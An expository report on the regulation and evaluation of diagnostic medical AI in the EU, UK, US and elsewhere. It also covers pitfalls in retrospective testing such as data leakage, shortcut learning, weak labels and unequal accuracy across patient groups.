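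An awkward side effect of this exemption is that a company can keep selling an old machine learning model unchanged without meeting the new duties, but must meet them all if it substantially redesigns the model to correct a weakness. The effect will depend largely on what regulators treat as a significant change in design.

### The argument over a single route

MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) sets out the device industry's objection. The trade association wanted lawmakers to put any AI requirements into device law and drop the parallel duties. It argued that the MDR already sets rigorous standards for safety and performance, so a second law adds cost and delays patients' access without making products safer. The association's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity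 and monitor the product after sale, so a separate AI assessment would repeat the work.

In March 2026, the European Parliament sided with the industry and voted by a large majority to move medical device law from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, according to Medical Device Network. Makers of Section A products must comply with the Act directly. Only a few of its provisions apply to Section B products, including the rule that classes a system as high-risk. The member states opposed the change, and medical devices stayed in Section A, though machinery moved to Section B.

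Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that the move would leave diagnostic AI labelled "high-risk" but without meaningful high-risk duties. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, also wanted to keep the existing regime. It noted that the AI Act already lets device makers combine procedures, and asked for more guidance and stable law.

The industry's complaint about duplicated assessment is fairly weak, because the same notified body can check a product against both the AI Act and the medical device rules in one procedure, and a maker can add the AI Act's quality requirements to its existing quality system. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger. Companies have to design products now for duties that begin in 2028, without the standards that explain how to comply and without knowing which duties the European Commission will relax.

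The critics' strongest point is that Europe could lose the general rules on training data, logs and oversight before it has any specific to medicine. When lawmakers moved machinery to Section B, they ordered the European Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A similar order for medical devices, with a similar date, would answer much of the objection.

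### The proposed revision of device law

The European Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to simplify the MDR would also move medical devices to Section B. If lawmakers pass it in that form before August 2028, the high-risk duties might never apply directly to diagnostic AI.

The proposal would loosen several of the checks on devices in general:

- Certificates would no longer expire after a maximum of five years. Notified bodies would review each device periodically instead, according to its risk.
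- For classes IIa and IIb, a notified body could examine the file of one representative device for a whole category, or even for a maker's entire portfolio.
- Routine surveillance audits could take place every two years where no safety problems had emerged.
- More kinds of data would count as clinical data, and more makers could rely on non-clinical data alone.
- Notified bodies and makers could agree on predetermined change control plans, which would bring Europe closer to American practice.

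The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11. A European Commission official said the aim was to match software's class to its clinical risk, at a meeting covered by RAPS, the regulatory professionals' society. Lawyers disagree about what the new wording would do. Gleiss Lutz thinks it would make class I the general rule for software used in diagnosis, which it calls a fundamental change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health IT, argues in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation.

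The disagreement matters because a device's class also decides whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. Diagnostic software that dropped to class I would normally need no notified body, so it would no longer count as high-risk. A change of wording in device law could therefore remove both the outside check before sale and the AI duties, even if lawmakers left devices in Section A.

In June 2026 the member states broadly supported the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that several worried about the cumulative effect of the simplifications. Several also favoured one framework for AI devices, although some wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements within device law. The member states have since reached a position. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations,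 welcomes progress in the reform but warns that fewer independent checks would leave safety gaps. Its members sell independent testing, so, like the device makers, it has an interest in the outcome.

The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version of the MDR and IVDR revisions that largely keeps the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). In June, the Council had expected the vote a few months later than that. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a common text. Until they do, the current Rule 11 and assessment procedures remain the law.

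### The United Kingdom's existing law and its plans

The UK has two regimes. EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the responsible authority, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. In Great Britain, the main rules are the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implemented the EU directives that came before the MDR. The 2002 regulations have no equivalent of Rule 11, so manufacturers can place much more software in class I and declare its conformity themselves.

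The MHRA set up a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission, chaired by Professor Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's finding that many AI devices are in class I by their makers' own declaration, which leaves regulators knowing little about their risks and benefits. The commission wants a new classification system based on clinical risk, with proportionate treatment for products that really are low-risk. This would move software into higher classes in Britain, while the EU is considering moving some of it into lower ones.

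The best-known recommendation is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the "L-plates" learner drivers display. Healthcare providers that can show they are ready for a new model would use it first, under close supervision and tight limits. The maker would collect evidence there and then apply for fuller authorisation.

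Staged authorisation could produce evidence that stored data cannot, such as whether staff act on alarms and whether the software works with the hospital's own scanners. But the first patients would encounter the product before that evidence exists. Close supervision protects them only if staff also search for missed cases, through later scans, biopsies or a second reading of cases the software marked as normal. Without this follow-up, a scheme could move a product to the next stage because nobody had looked for its errors. The number of hospitals with enough staff for this work may also limit how many products could enter the scheme.

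The National Commission also recommends letting the MHRA authorise changes to a model in advance, because the current framework makes timely updates difficult. American change control plans have a similar rationale. The Commission also wants devices to be monitored continuously in real use after they are sold, and a public source where patients can look up a device's safety information.

Under the National Commission's shared-responsibility model, hospitals, professionals and regulators would each have defined duties alongside the maker. Contracts between makers and hospitals would specify the risk controls each side must provide, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once a product is in use. A toolkit would help hospitals judge whether they are ready for a given product. The commission also asked the health department to work on redress for patients who receive substandard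 care as AI spreads, and recommended stronger enforcement powers, including fines for makers that break the law.

The MHRA's call for evidence had found wide dissatisfaction with the current rules. On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), which sets out initial priorities and next steps. The National Commission was an advisory body with no statutory powers, and accepting its recommendations commits the government to act but does not itself change a maker's legal duties. New classes and penalties will need legislation, whereas the MHRA can issue guidance and run trial schemes sooner. So in December 2026 a maker in Great Britain could still put a class I product on the market by its own declaration, without first passing through a supervised stage.

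### AI Airlock

In 2024 the MHRA opened AI Airlock, a small regulatory sandbox in which companies and regulators work under supervision on problems that the rules do not yet handle well. Participants work on a defined regulatory question about their product, such as how to detect false statements in generated text or how to monitor a model after sale. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale.

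The first group in the MHRA's Airlock sandbox included Philips, with software that drafts the concluding summary of a radiology report, and Newton's Tree, with a service that monitors other companies' AI in hospitals. A second group followed in 2025. The National Commission wants regulators to make more use of sandboxes, and Airlock gives the MHRA some experience to build on. However, testing a procedure with a few volunteer companies that work closely with the regulator cannot show how it would work for hundreds of products or for companies reluctant to cooperate.

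### Good practice principles from IMDRF

Regulators can agree on what counts as good evidence even where their laws differ. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten guiding principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, building on a 2021 version from the American, Canadian and British regulators.

1. Understand the intended use well, and involve people from several disciplines throughout the product's life.
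2. Follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security.
3. Evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients.
4. Keep training data independent of test data.
5. Choose reference standards that are fit for purpose.
6. Suit the model to the available data and the intended use.
7. Assess the performance of the human and the AI together, in the setting where they will work.
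8. Test the device under clinically relevant conditions.
9. Give users clear and essential information.
10. Monitor models in use, and manage the risks of retraining.

The fourth principle calls for training and test data to be kept separate. If scans from one patient appear in both, the model may recognise the patient and seem more accurate than it is, which can invalidate the whole study. The seventh principle, which concerns how well clinicians and software perform together, is harder to satisfy. Software with a sensitivity of 95% adds little if radiologists dismiss its correct alarms, and a test of the software alone would not reveal this.

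The principles have no legal force, and no authority certifies makers against them. They also set no numerical requirements, so two companies can both claim to follow the third principle after testing on very different samples. National regulators give the principles practical effect by writing the same ideas into guidance or special controls, as the FDA did in much of its 2025 draft.

### World Health Organization guidance

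The World Health Organization (WHO) writes guidance for governments, including many whose device regulators have few staff. Its *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) covers documentation, risk management, validation, data quality, privacy and cooperation between the parties involved. WHO asks developers to document how they selected and used their data, and to test models on data independent of the training set.

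WHO also goes further than IMDRF on clinical evidence. It describes randomised trials as the gold standard for comparing clinical performance and suggests them especially for the highest-risk tools. For other tools, it suggests considering prospective tests in real use against a suitable comparator. Few legal routes to market in Europe or the United States require this much evidence for diagnostic software.

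A 2021 WHO report on ethics set out six principles, including human autonomy, transparency and equity. WHO added guidance on large generative models in 2024. These documents are advisory and do not bind companies or member countries. A health ministry without its own specialists can still use them as a checklist when it buys software, and ask whether a product cleared abroad has been tested on patients like its own.

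### Model updates in Japan, China and South Korea

Japan's approach to updates is the closest to the American one. Since 2020, a maker there has been able to have the regulator confirm a change plan, then make the planned improvement after a notification instead of seeking a new approval. Under China's 2022 review guideline, a change to the algorithm itself generally needs a new registration step, while retraining on new data needs one only if performance differs from the registered version by a statistically significant amount. With a small test set, a real decline will often not be statistically significant. For example, a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 84% on two sets of 50 cases each would not be. South Korea has a separate law for digital medical products, in force since January 2025, under which the regulator reviews significant changes and makers keep records of minor ones.

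## Diagnostic software that no regulator reviews

Premarket review covers only some of the software that the law treats as a medical device. Some software that helps diagnose people falls outside that legal definition. Some falls within it, but the regulator has announced that it will not enforce the rules. In other cases the law lets a company, or a hospital that built its own model, vouch for the product without outside review.

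In the United States, most of these gaps in review come from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed five kinds of software from the definition of a device. They include software for administrative support, wellness software and some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians recommendations about a patient. Makers of exempt software don't have to give the FDA evidence before sale or report harm afterwards. The FDA can regulate a decision support function as a device if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but it must first give notice and take comments.

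### The four criteria

Decision support software falls outside device law only if it meets four statutory criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance is not binding, but developers rely on it to predict whether the FDA will object to a product.

1. The software must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern of repeated measurements. A single glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information, whereas the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Software that checks those readings every 30 minutes and notifies a clinician of possible low blood sugar is therefore a device. This criterion keeps software that reads scans under FDA review.
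2. The software must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines, whose relevance to care rests on well-understood and accepted sources. Software that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test does so. A version that adds genetic variants with no established link to the prediction does not. It also fails the first criterion, because the FDA counts genetic sequences as patterns.
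3. The software must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A ranked list of diagnostic tests for a doctor to consider meets this criterion. A calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take fails it, because its user is the patient.
4. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software. The FDA gives the example of software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the decision is not urgent. It is still a device, because the doctor cannot see which information it used, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or what drove the recommendation.

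In European law, Rule 11 covers even software that only informs a diagnosis, and the EU's top court has held that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions may be a medical device, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains. In the United States, by contrast, drug interaction warnings are one of the FDA's standard examples of exempt software.

### What changed in January 2026

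The FDA revised its decision support guidance on 6 January 2026, with no change to the statute, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software failed the third criterion if it gave one answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the rule against single answers seemed to require developers to list several options even when only one made clinical sense.

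The FDA now allows software to give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, meaning the agency chooses not to apply the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, stress that such software still fails the third criterion, so the FDA could withdraw this discretion without a change in the law.

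The tolerance does not cover software that shows only one option when others are appropriate. Such software remains a regulated device, as Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* emphasises. But the FDA has not explained how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate. In one of its examples, software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software has to estimate this for each patient, so an overconfident model will show a single diagnosis in cases where a doctor should have seen several.

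The guidance also no longer treats time pressure and automation as reasons to fail the third criterion, as the 2022 version did. It considers them under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation and people under pressure rely more on automated advice. The change has little practical effect. The FDA tolerates software that predicts long-term cardiovascular risk but still regulates software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

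The boundary between device and non-device software is still uncertain. At an FDA town hall, published as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion, and that use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device.

Enforcement is a separate problem. The FDA lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, as a device. Yet MedCity News (2026) reported that many sepsis tools had operated as decision support without FDA review, and that Bayesian Health won the first clearance for continuous AI monitoring for sepsis only in May 2026.

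### Software that drafts a radiology summary

Radiology reports usually end with a short summary of what the findings mean. Suppose a radiologist dictates the size and shape of a lung nodule on a chest scan. Software reads the dictated text, applies a published guideline and drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which the radiologist edits and signs. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, an expert named Lotter notes that the FDA would have regulated this product under the earlier version of its guidance because it gives a specific diagnostic recommendation. Small changes to the product can affect whether the FDA regulates it.

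| What the software does | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis from clinical guidelines | Does not enforce device rules | Only one option is clinically appropriate, and the radiologist reviews the draft |
| Also measures the nodule on the scan | Regulates it | It analyses an image |
| Bases its recommendation on information that nobody can verify | Regulates it | The sources are not well understood and accepted |
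| Uses the reported findings of a suspected stroke to advise on transfer to another hospital | Regulates it | It directs an urgent decision |

This is a favourable case for an exemption, because the radiologist checking the draft has just looked at the scan. The check is weaker if the radiologist signs dozens of drafts an hour, or if the software omits a secondary finding from the summary. A referring doctor who reads only the summary would not learn of that finding. The MHRA chose a similar Philips product for its AI Airlock sandbox, so British regulators saw open questions about this kind of software.

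### Models that hospitals build for themselves

Article 5(5) of the EU's MDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from conformity assessment and CE marking. The institution must still meet safety standards and have a quality management system. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* notes that the exemption also covers combining or modifying existing products. It applies only if the institution does not produce the device on an industrial scale and no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

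A hospital currently may not transfer such a model to another institution. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the pending revision of the MDR would allow transfers for reasons of public health or patient safety. If an equivalent commercial product appeared, hospitals would have ten years before the exemption ended. Sharing would help small hospitals that cannot build models, but a model may perform worse outside the hospital where it was trained, and no notified body would have examined it for either hospital.

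The US position is less clear. The four criteria do not depend on who wrote the software, so a hospital's own model for reading scans fails the first criterion just as a company's does. But The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that, in practice, hospitals' in-house models frequently fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises his view that the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

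### Products that makers place in the lowest class

Self-declared class I software sold in Great Britain is still legally a medical device, so its maker must keep technical documentation, register with the MHRA and report serious incidents. Registration does not mean that the MHRA has examined the evidence.

Powered devices fall into class I unless a specific rule puts them higher. Until the planned reclassification becomes law, a maker can therefore keep software in class I by describing it as a source of information for the doctor, even if doctors treat its output as a diagnosis.

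### Tools that write the clinical note

Many doctors now use software that records a consultation and drafts the note. Covington reports that the FDA has treated some software that helps with documentation as administrative support, which need not meet the four criteria. That makes sense for a transcript but is harder to defend when the tool also proposes a billing code for a disease or adds a finding the doctor did not mention, because the suggestion may then become part of the patient's recorded diagnosis. The FDA has not said how it views the full range of these tools.

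At the town hall, an official thought that software analysing voice characteristics to make recommendations about mental illness would probably fail the first two criteria, because a voice recording is a signal. A tool that uses only the words spoken has a better claim to exemption.

In STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, Goodman and Morgan worry about management suggestions based on conversations that clinicians do not closely remember. A doctor who finishes notes at the end of the day may be unable to tell whether the patient really denied chest pain.

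### Wellness products

Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device under US law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes this exclusion from the FDA's choice not to enforce device requirements for software that links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of chronic disease.

In January 2026 the FDA opened its general wellness policy to wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels without piercing the skin. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the maker may not intend the product for diagnosis, offer it as a substitute for an authorised device, or use it to prompt specific medical action. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation, but the maker's own testing can be enough. The change reversed the FDA's position, stated in a warning letter to the wearables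 company WHOOP, that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

A wristband is now allowed to suggest that the wearer see a health professional when a reading falls outside a range suited to wellness, but not to call the reading abnormal or mention high blood pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger expect that giving this advice without a reason will confuse people. A missing alert could do more harm, since someone with high blood pressure may be reassured by it, and the FDA has not checked how often the band misses such people. The agency cautions that coverage by its policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

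### General chatbots

The FDA states in its decision support guidance that software that gives medical recommendations to patients is a device. A company that sells an app to diagnose rashes must therefore follow device law unless another FDA policy covers the app. The maker of a general chatbot, however, offers it for any subject and usually disclaims medical use. Because device status depends on intended use, the maker can argue that the chatbot is not a device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. That argument is weaker if the company advertises the chatbot for health questions.

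Covington notes that the January guidance does not address health chatbots and symptom checkers for the public, or AI generally. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, commented informally on Fox News about tools such as ChatGPT that simply provide information. He said "we're not going to outrun that lion", while promising to guard against major safety concerns (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). His remarks describe enforcement priorities and create no legal exemption, so a later commissioner could be stricter. They also leave open whether people judge their symptoms better with a chatbot, which only an experiment with members of the public can answer.

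### Whether a clinician can check the reasoning

Supporters of the exemptions argue that review delays useful tools, and that a clinician who can see the software's reasoning will catch its mistakes. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, adds in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* that uncertainty about which software counts as a device makes products worse. It argues that developers avoid device status by removing time-sensitive alerts or hiding the probability behind a warning, so doctors get vaguer warnings than the software could give.

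The objection is that clinicians often cannot check the software's reasoning. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* explains that a large language model's answer comes from a long series of probability calculations that no doctor can inspect, and that its explanation is also generated text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. The model may also cite a study that does not exist, or a real one that does not support the claim. At the town hall, the FDA's official nevertheless thought that a language model could meet the fourth criterion if it let the professional review the basis for its recommendations.

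These positions conflict less if "basis" means the medical grounds for a recommendation, not the model's internal workings. A doctor can check advice to avoid a drug because of an allergy without knowing how the software works. But if a model combines dozens of items from a record into a risk score, such as a 12% chance of deterioration, a doctor who knows the inputs still cannot verify the 12% and can only rely on evidence that the model is well calibrated.

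The evidence for scores exempt from review may be private or weak. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* criticises NarxCare, a proprietary opioid risk score whose basis clinicians may be unable to review, and cites reports of patients denied pain treatment after the score flagged them. A meta-analysis described by TechTarget found that prediction tools built into the widely used Epic health record system performed modestly in real-world use. Federal rules for certified health record software have required developers to disclose how they validate and update such models, including those outside FDA review, but The Regulatory Review warns of plans to remove that requirement.

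Researchers need to measure both the software's error rate and the share of its errors that doctors correct. Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 10 of 100 patients, while the software suggests the wrong diagnosis for 15. Suppose also that doctors accept every correct suggestion. If they correct a third of the wrong ones, 10 errors remain, the same number as without the software. If they correct two-thirds, 5 remain. If they correct only a fifth, 12 remain, and patients are worse off than without the software. The safety of the exemption depends on these two numbers, but the law requires no outside body to examine either.

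Experiments on automation bias can measure how often doctors follow wrong advice by mixing it with right advice. They should use the explanations the product actually shows and give doctors no more time than they have in a clinic. Researchers could also record how often doctors open the guideline or study behind a recommendation. The argument that review slows development needs data too, such as which features developers dropped to avoid review and whether patients lost anything as a result. The FDA has no specific recommendations for usability testing under the fourth criterion, though it may ask a company for such tests if it doubts that a product qualifies.

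The FDA's TEMPO pilot aims to give digital devices early market access in exchange for evidence. The agency may choose not to enforce premarket authorisation requirements for devices that treat or monitor chronic disease, provided that makers offer them through a particular Medicare payment programme. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that two of the first four participants use generative AI and that makers must report real-world performance. The FDA expects them to seek authorisation eventually, according to its *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*. Makers of exempt decision-support software have no such obligation.

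## Tests on stored data

Most of the evidence on diagnostic AI comes from retrospective tests. A team can run the software on thousands of stored scans or records within days and compare its output with what each patient turned out to have. The results can still be a poor guide to how the software will perform in a clinic, usually because of how the researchers chose, divided or labelled the data.

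### How researchers build a test

Researchers start by choosing cases. If they take every eligible patient over some period, the sample will look much like the clinic's patients. Picking some people with the disease and some healthy ones is quicker, but it tends to leave out the doubtful cases, which doctors most want help with.

Each case needs a reference standard, such as a biopsy, a laboratory test or the agreed opinion of several specialists. The people who set it should not see the software's output, because a specialist who has seen a mark on a scan may be inclined to agree with it.

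Next, the developers divide the data into a training set to fit the model, a smaller tuning set to choose its settings, and a test set that they hold out until the end. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. They put 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients in the training set, 10% in the tuning set and 20% in the test set, and kept the Indiana images for external validation.

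Finally, researchers calculate confidence intervals. One model, trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai, had an AUC of 0.931 on 30,450 held-out images from the same two places, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.927 to 0.936. On 3,807 Indiana images, its AUC was 0.815, and the interval was much wider, from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation from sampling. If the cases don't represent the patients the model is meant for, a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

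### Patients unlike those in the clinic

A test's specificity depends on which people without the condition it is tried on. In their review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) describe a model that finds neck fractures on CT scans. On data like its training data, its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity was 94%. On older trauma patients, its sensitivity was 86% but its specificity fell to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 in every 100 people without a fracture. Age-related changes in the spine, or poorer scans, may explain this. The study was weak because its researchers selected 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, and the reviewers rated it at high risk of bias.

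A model can also do better on outside data than on data from the same source as its training set. Zech and colleagues point out that this could happen if the outside set contains only clear examples that a doctor picked. Readers can therefore learn little from a good external result until they know who the patients were.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage happens when information from the test set reaches the model during development. This probably happens most often when images from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. The NIH collection has 112,120 images from 30,805 people, an average of between three and four each. If a developer randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing, a test image from someone with four X-rays would have a more than 99% chance of having at least one of the other three in the training set. The model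 could then score well by recognising that person's ribs or pacemaker. Zech and colleagues avoided this by assigning all of a patient's images to the same set.

Splitting data by patient still leaves the same hospital, scanners and staff in both the training and test sets, so it is no substitute for external validation. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026) examined 80 studies of AI for antimicrobial resistance and found seven that described a random split of a single dataset as "external validation" or "independent". Another 36 had tested on external data, but the reviewers' definition of external included later data from the developers' own institution, which is a weaker test than data from elsewhere.

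### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data but has nothing to do with it. A powerful shortcut available to the pneumonia model was the hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, and a separate network could tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart more than 99.9% of the time. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right were especially informative, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

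Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from can raise the score a lot in such a test. At those rates, about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and four in five of the other images came from the NIH. In a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, there is about a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so ranking by hospital orders them correctly. In another 25% or so of pairs, both come from the same hospital and a guess is right half the time. Together these give an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that used only the hospital. Their trained model scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's.

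To test this explanation, they built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out data but fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so testing only on held-out data would have favoured the model that did worse elsewhere.

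A model developed at a single hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network separated the two departments' images perfectly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the department an image came from to help predict the disease.

The COVID-19 pandemic made shortcuts likely. Few X-rays of the new disease existed, so many developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even the lettering on a marker, therefore predicted the disease.

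The team also built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, where they expected fewer shortcuts. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same source. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUC was 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost about half or more of their advantage over chance. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

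Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image gave more direct evidence. The model's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

External validation can miss shortcuts that also work at other hospitals. In one study, models used the position of the patient's shoulders, which differed between positive and negative images in both the training data and the external data. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model may learn to detect the tube, so it could score well at every hospital and still miss an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

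DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that these COVID-19 models were probably rarely, if ever, used clinically.

### Weak reference labels

Labelling 100,000 scans by hand is expensive, so developers often use software to extract labels from old radiology reports. Zech and colleagues did this for Mount Sinai's images, after training their software on reports they had labelled by hand. The software counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which they think partly explains the hospital's high rate of pneumonia. Testing a model against such labels measures how well it predicts a radiologist's wording. Diagnosing pneumonia also depends on symptoms, which an X-ray doesn't show.

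*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* compared four standard neural networks on a public dataset of children's X-rays and on cases from a Chinese hospital, where diagnoses combined laboratory, imaging and clinical evidence. Average F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, were up to 0.19 lower on the hospital cases, and scores for viral pneumonia were up to 0.32 lower. The two groups of children also differed in other ways, so how they were diagnosed may not account for the whole drop.

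Using a single expert as the reference standard causes a different error. If the software finds a nodule that the radiologist missed, the finding counts as a false alarm. If both miss it, the result counts as a correct negative. Biopsies and follow-up scans can resolve some of these cases, but only in patients who had them.

### Unequal accuracy across patient groups

Suppose a test set has 100 people with a disease, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority group. The software finds 83 of the 90 (92%) and 6 of the 10 (60%). Overall sensitivity is 89%, which looks acceptable. The 95% confidence interval for the minority group's sensitivity runs from about 26% to 88%, so the researchers cannot tell how large the gap is or be sure that there is one.

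Suleman and colleagues cite earlier findings that chest X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients. They also cite Yang and colleagues, who showed that AI can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray and that models relying on such cues do worse in new settings. These cues are a shortcut, like the hospital marker. If one group has more disease in the training data, a model can improve its overall score by raising its risk estimates for everyone in that group and lowering them for everyone else, but it then misses more sick people in the group it rates as low risk.

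The European Society of Radiology's statement *Inequity in imaging* attributes many such gaps to skewed datasets, such as those with few normal images. The obvious remedy is to add more data from the neglected group, to the test set as much as to the training set. If the test set in the example above had 100 sick patients from the minority, a sensitivity of 60% would have a confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

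### How models perform on outside data

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019), by Liu and colleagues, is the best-known comparison of AI with clinicians. They found 82 studies, but only 25 had tested a model on outside data, and only 14 of those had compared it with clinicians on the same cases. In those 14 studies, the models had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 92.5%, against 86.4% and 90.5% for the clinicians. These figures use each study's most accurate result, which makes both the models and the clinicians look better. Liu and colleagues considered the shortage of sound comparisons a major finding.

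Seven years later, outside testing is still the exception in many fields. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* (2026) found it in 11 of 40 studies, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) in 21 of 169, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026) in only 2 of 61.

When researchers do test on outside data, the loss in performance varies widely. The table draws on two meta-analyses, *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* (2026) and *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), and on single studies listed in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026).

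| Task | Developers' own data | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Early stomach cancer, pooled | Sensitivity 91%, specificity 93% | Sensitivity 82%, specificity 83% |
| Lupus, pooled | Sensitivity 92%, specificity 94% | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 92% |
| Parkinson's disease from brain MRI, one study | Accuracy 96.4% | Accuracy 98.2% |
| Parkinson's disease from body fluids, one study | AUC 0.83 | AUC 0.72 |
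| Parkinson's disease from the voice, one study | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.78 |

In the lupus row, results vary widely around a reassuring average. The 95% prediction interval for sensitivity on outside data, which estimates where a new study's result would fall, runs from 32% to 99%. The stomach cancer row rests on only four external studies, and there are signs that less favourable ones went unpublished.

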